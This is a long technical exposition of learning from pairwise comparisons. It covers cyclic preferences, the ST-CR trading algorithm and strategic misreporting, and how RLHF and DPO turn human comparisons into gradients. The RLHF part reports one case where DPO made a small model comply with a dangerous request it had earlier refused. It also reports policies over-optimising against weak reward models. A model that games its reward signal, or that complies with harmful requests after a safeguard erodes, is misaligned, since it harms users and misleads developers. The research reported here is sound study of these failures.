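If a smooth utility represents the preferences and x* is its unconstrained maximum, a level-set gap of ε guarantees an optimality gap of at most Lε²/2. A small optimality gap does not guarantee a small level-set gap, because on a very flat utility an option can be far from the best and still have almost the same utility. The faster rate of Richtárik and Mahran's method, which concerns the optimality gap, therefore does not automatically apply to the level-set gap. Scheinberg and Xiong prove that methods moving only along combinations of the directions found so far cannot improve on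 the order D²/ε² in general. Their hard example has one more setting than the number of steps, so it gives little information about problems with few settings. The smallest possible number of comparisons is still unknown.

The theory requires exact answers, or bounded-error answers corrected by majority vote, so it does not cover smooth judges. It also does not cover some panels that decide by majority, even if each member meets all the assumptions.

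### Preferences that go round in a circle

Let three judges rank options A, B and C as follows:

| Judge | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Two of the three judges prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The majority's preferences are complete but not transitive. No utility can represent them, since f(A) would have to exceed f(B), f(B) exceed f(C), and f(C) exceed f(A). No option is best, and a learner that always keeps the winner of the latest comparison can cycle through the three options forever. A Bradley–Terry fit gives all three the same score and predicts an even split on every pair, although the judges split two to one on each.

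A local direction can still make sense, because the comparison gradient is defined only by choice probabilities. It is the direction in which a small change is most likely to win against the current option. *The Almost Sure Evolution of Hierarchy Among Similar Competitors* (Cebra and Strang, 2024) shows why such small changes are usually easy to rank. The paper studies contests in which one competitor's advantage over another varies smoothly with their traits, and the same mathematics applies to options. Where the gradient of the advantage is not zero, the part of the advantages that a ranking explains shrinks in proportion to the size of the neighbourhood, while the cyclic part shrinks at least as fast as the square of that size. The chance of a cycle among randomly chosen neighbours therefore tends to zero as the neighbourhood shrinks. Where the gradient is zero, both parts can shrink at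 the same rate and cycles can persist.

Even if every neighbourhood has a clear ranking, the directions may not lead to a best option. Suppose a judge compares two settings x and y, both within distance 1 of the origin, and prefers y to x with probability

1/2 + γ(x₁y₂ − x₂y₁).

The comparison gradient at x is γ(−x₂, x₁), which is perpendicular to the line from the origin to x. A learner that follows it in very short steps moves anticlockwise around a circle. Each new setting is more likely than not to beat the one before, yet the learner ends up back where it started. Three settings spaced evenly around the circle of radius 1 form a cycle like A, B and C, and for γ = 1/4 each one beats the one before it 72 percent of the time.

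This cannot happen with a panel of smooth judges who each have their own utility and a fixed link slope. Their comparison gradient is the gradient of p₁γ₁f₁ + p₂γ₂f₂ + …, so a learner who follows it in short steps always increases this function, even if the panel's majorities form cycles among distant options. A learner can check for the problem by summing the comparison gradient along a closed path. The total is always zero for such a panel, whereas one anticlockwise loop around the circle of radius 1 gives 2πγ.

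## Learning a trading partner's preferred direction from accepted and rejected offers

The methods in the earlier sections let the learner ask about any pair of options. In a negotiation, each question is an offer, and the proposer must carry out the trade if the other side accepts. Murthy, Karabag and Topcu (2024) adapt cone refinement to this situation in *Sequential Resource Trading Using Comparison-Based Gradient Estimation*. Their method is called Sequential Trading with Cone Refinements (ST-CR).

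Two traders, a proposer and a partner, hold some amount of each of d resources. An offer is a list q of changes to the proposer's holdings. With coffee and milk, q = (0.1, −0.1) means the proposer receives 0.1 cups of coffee and gives up 0.1 cups of milk. If the partner accepts, the proposer's holdings change by q and the partner's by −q. The proposer knows what both traders hold but not the partner's utility.

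Murthy and colleagues assume that both traders are greedily rational. The proposer offers only trades that improve its own utility, and the partner accepts every offer that does not lower its own. The aim is a weakly Pareto optimal allocation, where no feasible trade would make both traders better off.

When the partner rejects a small trade, it prefers its present holdings, so its gradient is within 90 degrees of q, the change the trade would have made to the proposer's holdings. The proposer would have gained from the trade, so its gradient is also within 90 degrees of q. Each rejection therefore removes half of the possible directions and puts the two gradients on the same side of a plane. After enough rejections, both lie in one narrow cone. The traders then want nearly the same things in the same proportions, so few trades would benefit both.

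### An example with coffee and milk

Murthy and colleagues give this utility for someone who likes coffee with a little milk:

f(c, m) = −(c − 1.9)² − (0.1c − 1.9m)² − (m − 0.1)²,

where c and m are cups of coffee and milk. It is highest at 1.9 cups of coffee and 0.1 of milk. Suppose the partner has this utility and holds 1.7 cups of coffee and 0.3 of milk. Its gradient is (0.48, −1.92), so it wants more coffee and, four times as strongly, less milk. For the proposer, let an extra cup of coffee be worth 5 and an extra cup of milk cost 6. Both traders want to gain coffee and lose milk, so it isn't obvious what they could exchange.

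ST-CR searches for a trade as follows:

1. Offer a change in each resource separately, with the sign that benefits the proposer.
2. If the partner rejects them all, start with a cone of half-angle 90 degrees around the sum of the rejected offers.
3. Make d − 1 offers that are perpendicular to the cone's axis and to each other, again with signs that benefit the proposer.
4. If the partner rejects these too, enclose the remaining directions in a narrower cone and return to step 3.

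The search stops when the partner accepts, the cone is narrow enough or the proposer runs out of offers. With trades of length 0.1, it goes like this:

| Offer | Coffee to proposer | Milk to proposer | Proposer's gain | Partner's gain | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.100 | 0 | +0.500 | −0.058 | reject |
| 2 | 0 | −0.100 | +0.600 | −0.238 | reject |
| 3 | −0.071 | −0.071 | +0.071 | −0.128 | reject |
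| 4 | +0.100 | 0 | +0.500 | −0.058 | reject |
| 5 | +0.087 | +0.050 | +0.133 | +0.037 | accept |

In this example, 0 degrees means "more coffee" and 90 degrees means "less milk". The partner's true direction is 76 degrees and the proposer's is 50. The first two rejections put the cone's axis at 45 degrees, and the third moves it to 90 and reduces the half-angle to 60. The fourth offer repeats the first because the method starts with a half-angle of 90 degrees, even though the first two rejections have already confined the direction to a quarter of the circle. The fourth rejection moves the axis to 60 degrees and reduces the half-angle to 49. In the fifth offer, which is perpendicular to this axis, the proposer takes some unwanted milk along with the coffee, and both traders gain.

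The proposer then offers the same trade again, since the partner's gradient changes little over a short distance. The partner accepts, but now gains only 0.002. A third round would leave it 0.033 worse off, so it rejects, and the search starts again from the new allocation.

### Why the proposer cannot make the opposite offer

The original cone refinement checks each sign with a three-point test, which here would require offering −q as well as q. But the proposer would take a loss if the partner accepted −q, so ST-CR has to use two-point tests, which can give the wrong sign when a trade overshoots.

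With trades of 0.4 cups, for example, the partner would reject the fifth offer too, although the partner would gain from a smaller trade in the same proportions. The proposer would then cut away the half of the cone that contains the partner's true direction.

To allow for such errors, ST-CR narrows the cone more slowly than the original method. Each round multiplies the sine of the half-angle by √(1 − 1/(2d)) instead of √(1 − 1/d). After the mistaken cut in the example, the new cone ends at 76.2 degrees and just includes the true direction, at 76.0 degrees. With the original factor, the cone would have ended at 67.7 degrees and excluded it.

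The cautious rule needs about twice as many rounds when there are many resources. But each direction takes one offer instead of two comparisons, so the total is about the same.

As with any two-point test, a wrong sign is possible only if the partner's slope along the offer is at most Lh/2, where h is the length of the trade. If all the slopes are small, the partner's gradient is short. If at least one slope is much larger, reversing the small ones turns the gradient only slightly, and the wider cone allows for that change.

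### What a run of rejections guarantees

Suppose the partner's utility is smooth and it rejects k offers in a row. Let r be the number of completed rounds of step 3, which is (k − d)/(d − 1) rounded down. Murthy and colleagues prove that at least one of these statements is true:

- the angle between the two gradients is less than 2 arcsin((1 − 1/(2d))^(r/2));
- the partner's gradient has length at most κ√d·Lh, where κ depends on d and k.

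If both utilities are concave and at least one has a bounded gradient, either statement limits how much the traders can still gain together. When the angle between the gradients is φ, any trade that helps both must be within φ of perpendicular to the proposer's gradient. Its benefit to the proposer is at most sin φ times the gradient's length times the size of the trade. For φ = 10 degrees, sin φ is about 0.17. If the second statement holds, the partner has little to gain from any trade. So after finitely many offers, the proposer either finds a mutually beneficial trade or knows that no feasible trade can improve both utilities by more than some ε.

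Getting the angle below 10 degrees takes many rejections, 57 with three resources and 193 with five. The second bound is also weak, because κ grows as the cone narrows. In the coffee example, 19 rejections are enough for 10 degrees, but ruling out the second case for a gradient as long as the partner's would require trades shorter than about 0.0008 cups.

A separate theorem covers an endless series of accepted trades. It assumes that the trades shrink at a suitable rate, that both utilities have a minimum curvature, and that every trade makes an angle clearly below 90 degrees with the direction at least one trader prefers. The allocation then approaches a point where one trader has everything it wants. (The printed proof takes a lower bound on utility from the minimum curvature, which gives only an upper bound, but smoothness can supply the missing step.)

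Trading often ends with both sides still wanting more of the same goods. The trades that would still benefit both sides are then almost perpendicular to both gradients, which violates the angle condition. Murthy and colleagues show that if no offer in a round satisfies this condition, the allocation is approximately weakly Pareto optimal.

### Simulated traders

Murthy and colleagues tested ST-CR on random quadratic utilities, averaging results over 500 scenarios per setting. Each trader started with 100 units of every resource and could exchange at most 5 units of each per trade. Most of the baselines made random offers that benefited the proposer, and some of these started from the last accepted trade. The remaining baseline, the greedy concession algorithm, guessed the partner's utility and made the offer with the highest expected gain for the proposer.

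ST-CR reached a given total benefit with fewer offers than the baselines, especially when the traders wanted similar things. Its lead grew when the number of resources rose from three to five. With enough offers, however, plain random search overtook it in total benefit in the whole-unit trials, and the greedy algorithm gave the proposer more benefit. Total benefit is the sum of the two traders' utilities, so it depends on the scale chosen for each utility, and accepted and rejected offers cannot determine those scales.

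### Trading fruit with people

In the user study, 145 people recruited online each traded three kinds of fruit with one of the algorithms for up to ten minutes. Both sides started with 50 units of each fruit. Participants chose a target allocation and could earn a bonus of up to $3 for getting close to it. They could reply with counteroffers. A language model translated these into numbers, and ST-CR used them to make additional cuts of the cone.

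Murthy and colleagues grouped the sessions by the angle between the changes the two sides wanted. A small angle means the sides competed for the same fruit. The table shows the average total benefit, with the number of sessions in brackets.

| Angle between goals | ST-CR | Greedy concession | Random offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–60° | −454 (9) | −901 (7) | −491 (6) |
| 60–120° | 568 (25) | 543 (29) | 327 (36) |
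| 120–180° | 1,368 (15) | 1,317 (7) | 1,634 (11) |

ST-CR had the highest average in the first two groups, but the results varied so much that no difference between it and a baseline reached twice the standard error of that difference. The clearest result was in completed trades, where ST-CR averaged 10.0 per session, compared with 5.7 for random offers and 4.1 for the greedy algorithm. It made more offers in total (28, against 23 and 18) but fewer per accepted trade.

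Random offers did better when the two sides had complementary goals. In that case, offering what the proposer wants most tends to benefit both. ST-CR's perpendicular offers can miss this direction and produce trades that hardly matter to either side.

People often accepted trades that moved them away from their stated targets. When goals competed, 67 percent of the trades accepted from ST-CR lowered the participant's estimated benefit, as did more than 90 percent of those accepted from either baseline. With complementary goals, the share of accepted trades that did so was 31 percent for ST-CR and 11 percent for random offers. The estimates rely on a simple quadratic utility around the target, so they may not reflect what people wanted. But if they are roughly right, many participants did not follow the acceptance rule that the guarantee depends on.

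### When rejecting a good offer pays

A partner can also break the rule deliberately. In the coffee example, suppose the partner rejects the fifth offer even though it would gain 0.037 by accepting. ST-CR treats the rejection as honest and makes a sixth offer, which the partner does dislike. The seventh offer gives the proposer 0.083 cups of coffee and 0.056 of milk. The partner now gains 0.048, 30 percent more than from the fifth offer, while the proposer's gain falls from 0.133 to 0.078.

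The wider cone does not protect against all such lies. It allows for wrong signs on small slopes, but a strategic partner can reverse any answer. A long series of false rejections would lead the proposer to conclude that no deal is possible.

*Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013) analyses this problem for a seller who repeatedly offers a price to the same buyer. A buyer who rejects good prices early can teach the seller to charge less later. The seller's loss is the difference between the revenue the best fixed price would earn from an honest buyer and the revenue the seller actually earns. If the buyer values future purchases as much as present ones, this loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds, whatever pricing algorithm the seller uses.

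An impatient buyer gains less by waiting for a lower price. When the buyer values the good at a fixed amount and discounts the future at a constant rate, the seller can limit its loss to order √T over T rounds with a simple rule that lowers the price after each rejection. *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (2014) reduces this loss to within a logarithmic factor of the minimum, using a pricing method designed to deter false rejections.

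Leonid Hurwicz showed in 1972 that, without money, no rule for trade between two people can always make honesty the best policy, leave neither side worse off and capture all joint gains. According to *Strategy-Proof Exchange* (Barberà and Jackson, 1995), rules that make honesty optimal amount to trading in a finite number of proportions fixed in advance, which necessarily wastes some gains. ST-CR instead adjusts its proportions to the partner's answers, and the partner in the example exploited this.

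Payments can restore honesty. Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, consider a planner who asks each agent K comparisons, estimates everyone's costs and then chooses an allocation. Each agent receives a payment equal to

(lowest possible total cost to the others) − (total cost to the others under the chosen allocation),

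calculated from the others' answers. The agent cannot influence the first term. After subtracting its own cost, it is therefore best off when the planner minimises the total cost to everyone, and honest answers help the planner do so. Because the planner only has estimates, lying may still gain an agent a little, but with high probability no more than an amount of order d/√K, up to logarithmic factors. The result assumes Bradley–Terry answers with a known link slope and costs that are linear in known features.

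### More than two agents

ST-CR stops when it finds no more joint gains, even if the allocation heavily favours one side. *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (Gupta, Karabag and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two agents who must agree on a number between 0 and 1, where one wants 0 and the other wants 1. No change helps both agents, so a search for joint gains stays at its starting point.

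They propose a mediator who follows the sum of all the agents' preferred directions, each weighted by the distance to that agent's ideal point. In the example, this leads to 1/2 from any starting point. The result stays the same under any smooth, strictly increasing transformation of an agent's utility, so an agent gains nothing by exaggerating the strength of its preferences. It can still change the outcome by misstating its ideal point. If the ideals were really 0 and 0.8, the second agent could move the outcome from 0.4 to 0.5 by claiming to want 1.

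Without a mediator, each agent may control only its own part of the outcome, such as its price in a market. In *Learning in Continuous Games from Pairwise Preference Feedback*, Barakat (2026) studies players who compare two of their own actions while the other players' actions stay fixed. These comparisons determine the pure Nash equilibria, the combinations of actions at which no player wants to change its action if the others keep theirs, but not a player's regret against the best single action in hindsight, which is the usual measure of learning in games.

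The obstacle is the same as with the two judges on a line, but the opponent's actions take the place of the judges. Suppose a player chooses z between 0 and 1, and its utility alternates between z and −z as the opponent switches actions. Over an even number of rounds, always choosing 0 gives zero regret. If the first utility is 3z instead of z, all comparisons have the same answers, but always choosing 0 now adds 2 to the regret with every pair of rounds.

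Barakat therefore defines a form of regret based on preferred directions instead of utilities. In each round, every player makes one comparison along a random line and steps towards the winner, as in the one-comparison ascent of Saha and colleagues. If each answer is correct with probability p > 1/2, the expected regret over T rounds grows as √(dT)/(p − 1/2), whatever the other players do.

Convergence to an equilibrium requires more structure, such as that of an ordinal potential game, where a single hidden function ranks each player's own actions exactly as that player does. In these games, the players approach the set of Nash equilibria with probability 1 if the steps and probe distances shrink at suitable rates and the utilities meet some regularity conditions, including one that rules out false local maxima in a player's own action. The players can still miss joint gains at such an equilibrium,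 because each considers only changes to its own action.

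## How preference training turns human comparisons into gradients

In the earlier sections, the judge compared the same options that the learner was adjusting. In language model training, developers adjust the model's parameters, often billions of them, but raters never see those parameters. A rater reads a prompt x and two responses, y and y′, and picks the better one. Preference training uses these choices to compute a direction in which to change the parameters.

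A language model is a policy, because it assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible response y to a prompt x. The developer knows the formula that determines these probabilities from the parameters θ, so a computer can calculate the gradient ∇log π(y|x) with respect to θ for any response. The formulas below leave out x, since both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. Training usually starts from a reference policy π_ref, a model that has already learned from ordinary text and example responses.

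### Fitting a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first trains a reward model to stand in for the rater. The model gives each response y a score r(y), which plays the role of the utility f. RLHF usually assumes a Bradley–Terry rater with link slope 1/4, who prefers y to y′ with probability σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)).

Developers fit the scores by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the reward model's parameters φ to make the observed labels as probable as possible. If y_w won and y_l lost, the loss for that pair is

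−log σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)),

as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out. A step that lowers this loss moves φ along

(1 − σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l))) · (∇_φ r(y_w) − ∇_φ r(y_l)).

The first factor measures how unexpected the label was. It is 0.1 if the model gave the winner a 90 percent chance and 0.9 if the model gave it a 10 percent chance. If the labels come from many raters who disagree, the scores tend to follow the Borda count described earlier.

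The second stage trains the policy to maximise

E[r(y)] − β·E[log(π(y)/π_ref(y))],

where E is the mean over responses drawn from π. The second mean is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π moves away from π_ref. The number β sets the price of moving away.

A response is a string of text, so the developer cannot differentiate the reward with respect to it. The gradient of the mean reward comes instead from the identity ∇π(y) = π(y)∇log π(y), which gives

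∇E[r(y)] = E[r(y)∇log π(y)].

In practice, the program samples responses, scores them, and makes the high-scoring ones more probable. It includes the penalty by subtracting β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) from each score. The standard algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), also limits how much one update can change the probabilities.

Only the first stage requires human labels. After that, the reward model can score any number of new responses, including kinds that no rater has compared.

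### Differentiating a loss on each pair

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the policy that maximises the penalised objective, which has a known form:

π*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Here Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives r(y) = β·log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β·log Z. Since Z is the same for both responses to a prompt, it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. DPO therefore defines an implicit reward r̂(y) = β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) and puts it into the loss above:

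L = −log σ(r̂(y_w) − r̂(y_l)).

A step that lowers this loss changes the policy's own parameters along

−∇L = β·σ(r̂(y_l) − r̂(y_w)) · (∇log π(y_w) − ∇log π(y_l)).

The step raises the winner's probability relative to the loser's. The factor σ(…) starts at 1/2, because both implicit rewards are zero when π = π_ref, and it falls as the policy learns to separate the pair. With β = 0.1, it falls to 0.1 only after the ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's has grown by a factor of about 3.5 billion. Modest changes in token probabilities can produce that much growth, because the probability of a long text is the product of hundreds of them. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model can degenerate without the σ factor.

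DPO controls only the ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's, so the winner's probability can fall. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of log π for the winner and loser. A small step of size a along g_w − g_l changes log π(y_w) by a·⟨g_w, g_w − g_l⟩, which is negative if g_l points in a similar direction to g_w but is longer. For example, with g_w = (1, 0) and g_l = (2, 1), the winner's log-probability falls by a and the loser's by 3a. The ratio still rises, and the lost probability goes to other responses. In *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, Chen and colleagues describe how training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can sharply raise the probability of "Yes". They also describe a case where DPO made a small model comply with a dangerous request it had previously refused.

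Zhang and Ying (2024) point out in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* that the formula for π* also has limits. It assumes that the policy can represent any distribution over responses and, in tasks with several steps, that each action has a predictable result. Writing text meets the second condition because adding a word only makes the text longer, but an agent that uses a website may get different results from the same action.

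### A gradient from wins and losses alone

A developer can also improve the policy without any formula for the reward. Let a slightly changed policy, with parameters θ′, compete against the current one, whose parameters θ stay fixed. Draw y from the changed policy and y′ from the current one, and let c be +1 if the judge prefers y and −1 otherwise. The win rate is the mean of (1 + c)/2. Its gradient with respect to θ′, at θ′ = θ, follows in three steps:

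1. By the identity used for the reward, the gradient is the mean of (1 + c)/2 · ∇log π(y).
2. The mean of ∇log π(y) by itself is zero, because probabilities always add up to 1. This leaves half the mean of c∇log π(y).
3. Both responses now come from the same policy, so exchanging them only reverses the sign of c. The mean of c∇log π(y) is therefore half the mean of c(∇log π(y) − ∇log π(y′)).

Together, these steps give

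∇(win rate) = ¼ · E[c(∇log π(y) − ∇log π(y′))].

Suppose a model has only two possible responses, A and B, and a single parameter θ with π(A) = σ(θ). At θ = 0 each response has probability 1/2, and ∇log π(A) − ∇log π(B) = 1. Half of all sampled pairs contain both responses, and the judge prefers A in 70 percent of them. Averaged over all pairs, ∇log π of the preferred response minus ∇log π of the rejected one is 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.2. The gradient of the win rate against the θ = 0 model is a quarter of this average, or 0.05 per unit of θ.

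The first step of DPO points in the direction of the win-rate gradient if the pairs are independent samples from the reference policy. At that step σ(…) is 1/2 for every pair, so the average step is β/2 times the mean of c(∇log π(y) − ∇log π(y′)), or 2β times the win-rate gradient. Later steps differ because the policy has moved while the pairs still come from π_ref, and the pairs no longer have equal weights. If the dataset contains responses from other models, even the first step may not follow the win-rate gradient. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, prove that lowering the DPO loss does not always raise the win rate.

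The win-rate gradient is the comparison gradient with the parameters of two policies in place of the two options. Unlike the comparison gradient, it exists even when the judge is exact and every label is certain, because a small change in θ makes some responses slightly more frequent and so changes the win rate smoothly.

*Ordinal Credit Assignment* (Yu, 2026) extends this approach to tasks with many steps. The learner compares several attempts from the same starting point and credits each action with its wins minus its losses against the other attempts still running. In six simulated environments, replacing numerical returns with comparisons in this method caused no detectable loss in performance. However, ordinary PPO with numerical rewards did better on one simulated running task.

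### Why a higher win rate can mean a lower reward

Let w(y) be the probability that y beats a random response from the current policy. The win-rate gradient is E[w(y)∇log π(y)], whereas the gradient of expected reward is E[r(y)∇log π(y)]. The win-rate gradient replaces each reward with a number between 0 and 1, so a disastrous response affects the gradient little more than a slightly inferior one.

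In an example from Yu, a safe action always earns 0, while a risky one earns 1 with probability 0.9 and −20 otherwise. The risky action has a mean reward of −1.1 but wins 90 percent of comparisons. For a policy with a single parameter θ, as before, that chooses each action with probability 1/2, making the risky action more likely raises the win rate at a rate of 0.1 per unit of θ and lowers expected reward at a rate of 0.275. With a Bradley–Terry judge, the risky action would still win 66 percent of comparisons.

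In the earlier sections, a learner with a smooth judge could avoid this distortion by shortening the probe. Taking short steps in θ doesn't help here, because the two responses the judge reads can still differ greatly. The win-rate gradient is close to γ times the reward gradient only if the policy's typical responses are almost equally good.

A reward model can in principle recover the size of a loss, since its scores have no upper or lower limit. But a response with a reward of −20 would beat one with a reward of 0 only about once in 500 million comparisons, so realistic data could show only that it is much worse. Using numerical rewards doesn't always avoid the problem either. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular algorithm, divides rewards by their spread within each group of responses, and in Yu's tests it chose the risky action in all 20 runs.

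Zhang and Ranganath connect the two objectives by showing that expected reward equals the average log-odds of winning, plus a constant, if the Bradley–Terry model is correct. Both objectives therefore average a function of the win probabilities, and preference data alone do not determine which function is right. Under the same assumption, an unrestricted policy maximises every such objective by always giving the best response. Real policies stay close to π_ref and cannot predict every outcome, so the choice of objective matters. In Zhang and Ranganath's experiments, though, the success of the optimisation predicted performance better than the choice of objective did.

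### Why labels need not grow with the number of parameters

If a model with a billion parameters answers a prompt with either A or B, the developer can calculate every coordinate of ∇log π(A) − ∇log π(B) exactly. The only unknown is how often the judge prefers A. A hundred labels are enough to estimate this to within about 5 percentage points, regardless of how many parameters the model has.

With many possible responses, each label still multiplies a vector that the developer knows, v = ∇log π(y) − ∇log π(y′). After n labelled pairs, the mean squared error of the estimated win-rate gradient is at most

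E‖v‖²/(16n).

The number of parameters does not appear, although it can affect the length of v. Local probing lacks this advantage because the learner has no formula connecting the parameters to the judge's answer.

To generalise to new responses, the learner needs a model of the judge. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features. For a language model, these could be the numbers in its last layer, which are far fewer than its parameters. Maximum likelihood then estimates the weights with an error of order √(d/n), so reaching an error of ε takes on the order of

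d/ε²

labels. Local probing takes d²/ε⁴, as Chen and colleagues proved. Ignoring constants, that is the square of the first number: for d = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, it is 10 billion instead of 100,000. The two values of ε measure errors in different things, so this comparison concerns growth rates only.

The saving comes from linearity. A linear reward has no curvature, so the learner can compare responses that differ greatly, and its weights are the same everywhere, so every label helps determine them. If curvature did not keep local probing from using a probe distance h as large as √d, the earlier variance bound of d²/(4h²m) for m answers would fall to d/(4m), and the number of answers needed would be of the same order, d/ε².

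Zhu and colleagues measure the error only along differences between responses that appear in the data. If no pair differs in a feature, the labels give no information about that feature's weight. Some experiments use this kind of model. For example, *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) trains a linear reward on fixed features from a Gemma 2 language model.

### What a wrong reward model costs

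Even when the reward is linear, a policy that always picks the response with the highest estimated reward can do badly because of gaps in the data. Zhu and colleagues construct problems in which such a policy earns on average at least 0.1 less reward than the best policy, however many labels there are. Raters have seldom compared some kinds of response, so the estimates for those responses are unreliable, and the policy picks the ones whose estimates happen to be too high. Subtracting an allowance for uncertainty from each estimate corrects this, provided the data cover the best responses well enough. The shortfall then shrinks as √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of labels.

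In practice, the assumed form of the reward is also wrong to some degree. In 2023, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect by using a large reward model in place of humans and training smaller ones on its labels. As a policy's KL divergence from its starting point grew, its true reward, as scored by the large model, first rose roughly as the square root of that divergence and then fell, a pattern known as over-optimisation.

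Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the number of labels to this picture. In their model, the rewards of different responses are independent normal variables, so a label reveals nothing about responses outside its pair. If p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt and K is the largest KL divergence allowed, no method can gain more than

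√(2·min{K, ln(1 + 2pn)})

standard deviations of reward from n labels. Moving further from π_ref than about ln(pn) adds nothing to this limit and risks over-optimisation. More labels raise the limit very slowly. With p = 1 and no restriction on K, it is 3.9 standard deviations for a thousand labels and 5.4 for a million.

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter model, and used each reward model to pick the best of up to 8,192 responses. For the smallest reward model, a curve in √(log n) explained 99.2 percent of the variation in the highest true gain, compared with 80.3 percent for √n. But log n explained 99.0 percent, so the data firmly support slow growth but are much weaker evidence for its exact form. The gains are also somewhat higher than a developer could expect, because Aouad and colleagues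 chose the stopping point using the true reward, which a developer does not have.

A more accurate reward model does not always train a better policy. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) studies this in creative writing. The reference judge was a large language model trained on Reddit votes for short stories. Smaller models learned from its verdicts and then served as judges for training policies with online DPO, which keeps labelling new pairs from the current policy. Some of these smaller judges wrote their reasoning before giving a verdict, and others gave only the verdict.

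The reasoning judges agreed with the reference more often than the verdict-only judges did on a fixed set of human-written stories. But in seven of eight matched settings, the verdict-only judges produced policies that the reference rated higher at their peak. In one run with a reasoning judge, the policy's rating climbed to 803 and then fell to 501. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means the policy at its peak would win about 85 percent of comparisons with the later version. In a separate test, a judge with 79.2 percent accuracy trained a better policy than a later version of the same judge with 82.3 percent accuracy.

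Human readers may not agree with these ratings. The reference judge is a verdict-only model from the same family, so it may favour policies trained by similar judges. When Raychev and colleagues asked a different model to compare the stories, it preferred those from the verdict-only runs in only 42 of 80 cases. In one setting, 94 percent of the stories from the highest-rated version of a policy began with the same line.

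Training against a weak judge can also harm a policy's broader performance. In *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), some policies trained against a small reward model won more than 90 percent of comparisons as scored by that model, while their accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by more than 10 points.

Collecting new comparisons from the improved policy and refitting the reward model helps reduce over-optimisation, because the new labels cover the responses the policy now gives. In simulations with a known true reward, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that over-optimisation shrank with each round, though the improvements levelled off after about three rounds. A stronger KL penalty is a cruder remedy because it can also prevent real improvement. Among the values of β that Raychev and colleagues tried with a verdict-only judge, the smallest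 gave the highest reference rating.

### Choosing which pairs to label

Generating another response usually costs much less than paying a person to compare two, so a developer can generate many responses to each prompt and have raters label only the most useful pairs.

For a Bradley–Terry rater, the information in one label about the parameters is

q(1 − q)·ggᵀ,

where q is the probability that the first response wins and g is the gradient of the difference between the two rewards. The factor q(1 − q) is largest for an even match. But responses of almost equal reward may also be almost identical, which makes g small. Suppose the only unknown is the slope of the reward along one feature, and the responses differ by t in that feature. If the true slope is 1, a label carries t²q(1 − q) of information. This is 0.0025 at t = 0.1 and reaches its maximum of 0.44 at t = 2.4, where the better response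 wins about 92 percent of the time. The most informative pair is therefore far from a tie.

With many features, a useful set of pairs must also cover different directions. In *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) add up the information from all the labelled pairs in one matrix. They prove upper and lower bounds on how far the policy trained by DPO falls short of the best one. The bounds have matching form and depend on the choice of pairs only through this matrix. Errors matter most in directions that change the policy's value, so labels should go mainly to pairs that reduce those errors. In their experiments with film reviews and dialogue, choosing pairs this way required fewer labels than common alternatives. They also describe an earlier method, PILAF, which changes how the model generates responses so that the gradient of the preference loss lines up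 with that of the true objective.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) describes another selection rule, which picks the pair whose outcome is most uncertain, regardless of how good the responses are. Double Thompson sampling instead draws a plausible reward for every response and picks the response with the highest, then repeats the draw to find an opponent. This directs more labels to responses that may be among the best.

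Selecting pairs carefully does not always improve results. Oh and colleagues compared random pairs with a rule that first chose the prompts on which the model was least certain, then the pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward. In online DPO with models of up to 7 billion parameters, the rule did not consistently improve win rate, and each round took about 20 times as long. It did protect one fragile model from sudden losses of general ability. They suggest that fresh responses from a capable model are already informative enough. They tested only one rule and used automated judges, so the result doesn't contradict Han and colleagues, who choose pairs before any labels exist and assume that labels are expensive.

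Preference training can work even when both responses in a pair are poor, because the gradient depends on the difference between them. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) reports that models can learn surprisingly well from pairs of weak responses when one is better than the other. However, the models learned nothing from some of these differences, and the gains levelled off as the quality of the preferred response rose.

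### The role of comparisons in 2026

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) calls RLHF the dominant way to align a pre-trained model with human values. Developers use comparisons mainly for qualities that are easier to recognise than to define, such as tone and helpfulness. When a program can check the result, as in mathematics or programming, they can reward correct answers directly. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on the later stages of training, preference tuning works well for shaping taste but poorly for correctness, and developers often skip it for reasoning and agent work.

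Even when training uses comparisons, the human labels may come from earlier work. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, includes an RLHF stage but collects no new labels. It takes prompts from a public preference dataset, ignores the recorded preferences, and scores the new responses with an existing open reward model. The policy therefore depends on comparisons that people made for other models, and no rater checks the responses it learns to give.

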